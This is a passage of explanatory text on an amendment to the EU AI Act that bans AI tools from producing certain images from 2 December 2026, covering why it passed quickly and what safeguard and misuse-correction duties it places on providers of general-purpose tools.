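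The legislators agreed on the ban within about six months of that outcry, and it applies from 2 December 2026. They could move quickly because they already had a proposal to amend the Act before them. Incident reports under Article 73 can't have prompted the ban, because the duty to report had not yet begun to apply to high-risk systems.

The ban also covers general-purpose tools if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers must correct misuse they observe or others report to them. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the requirement can become stricter without another amendment as methods improve.
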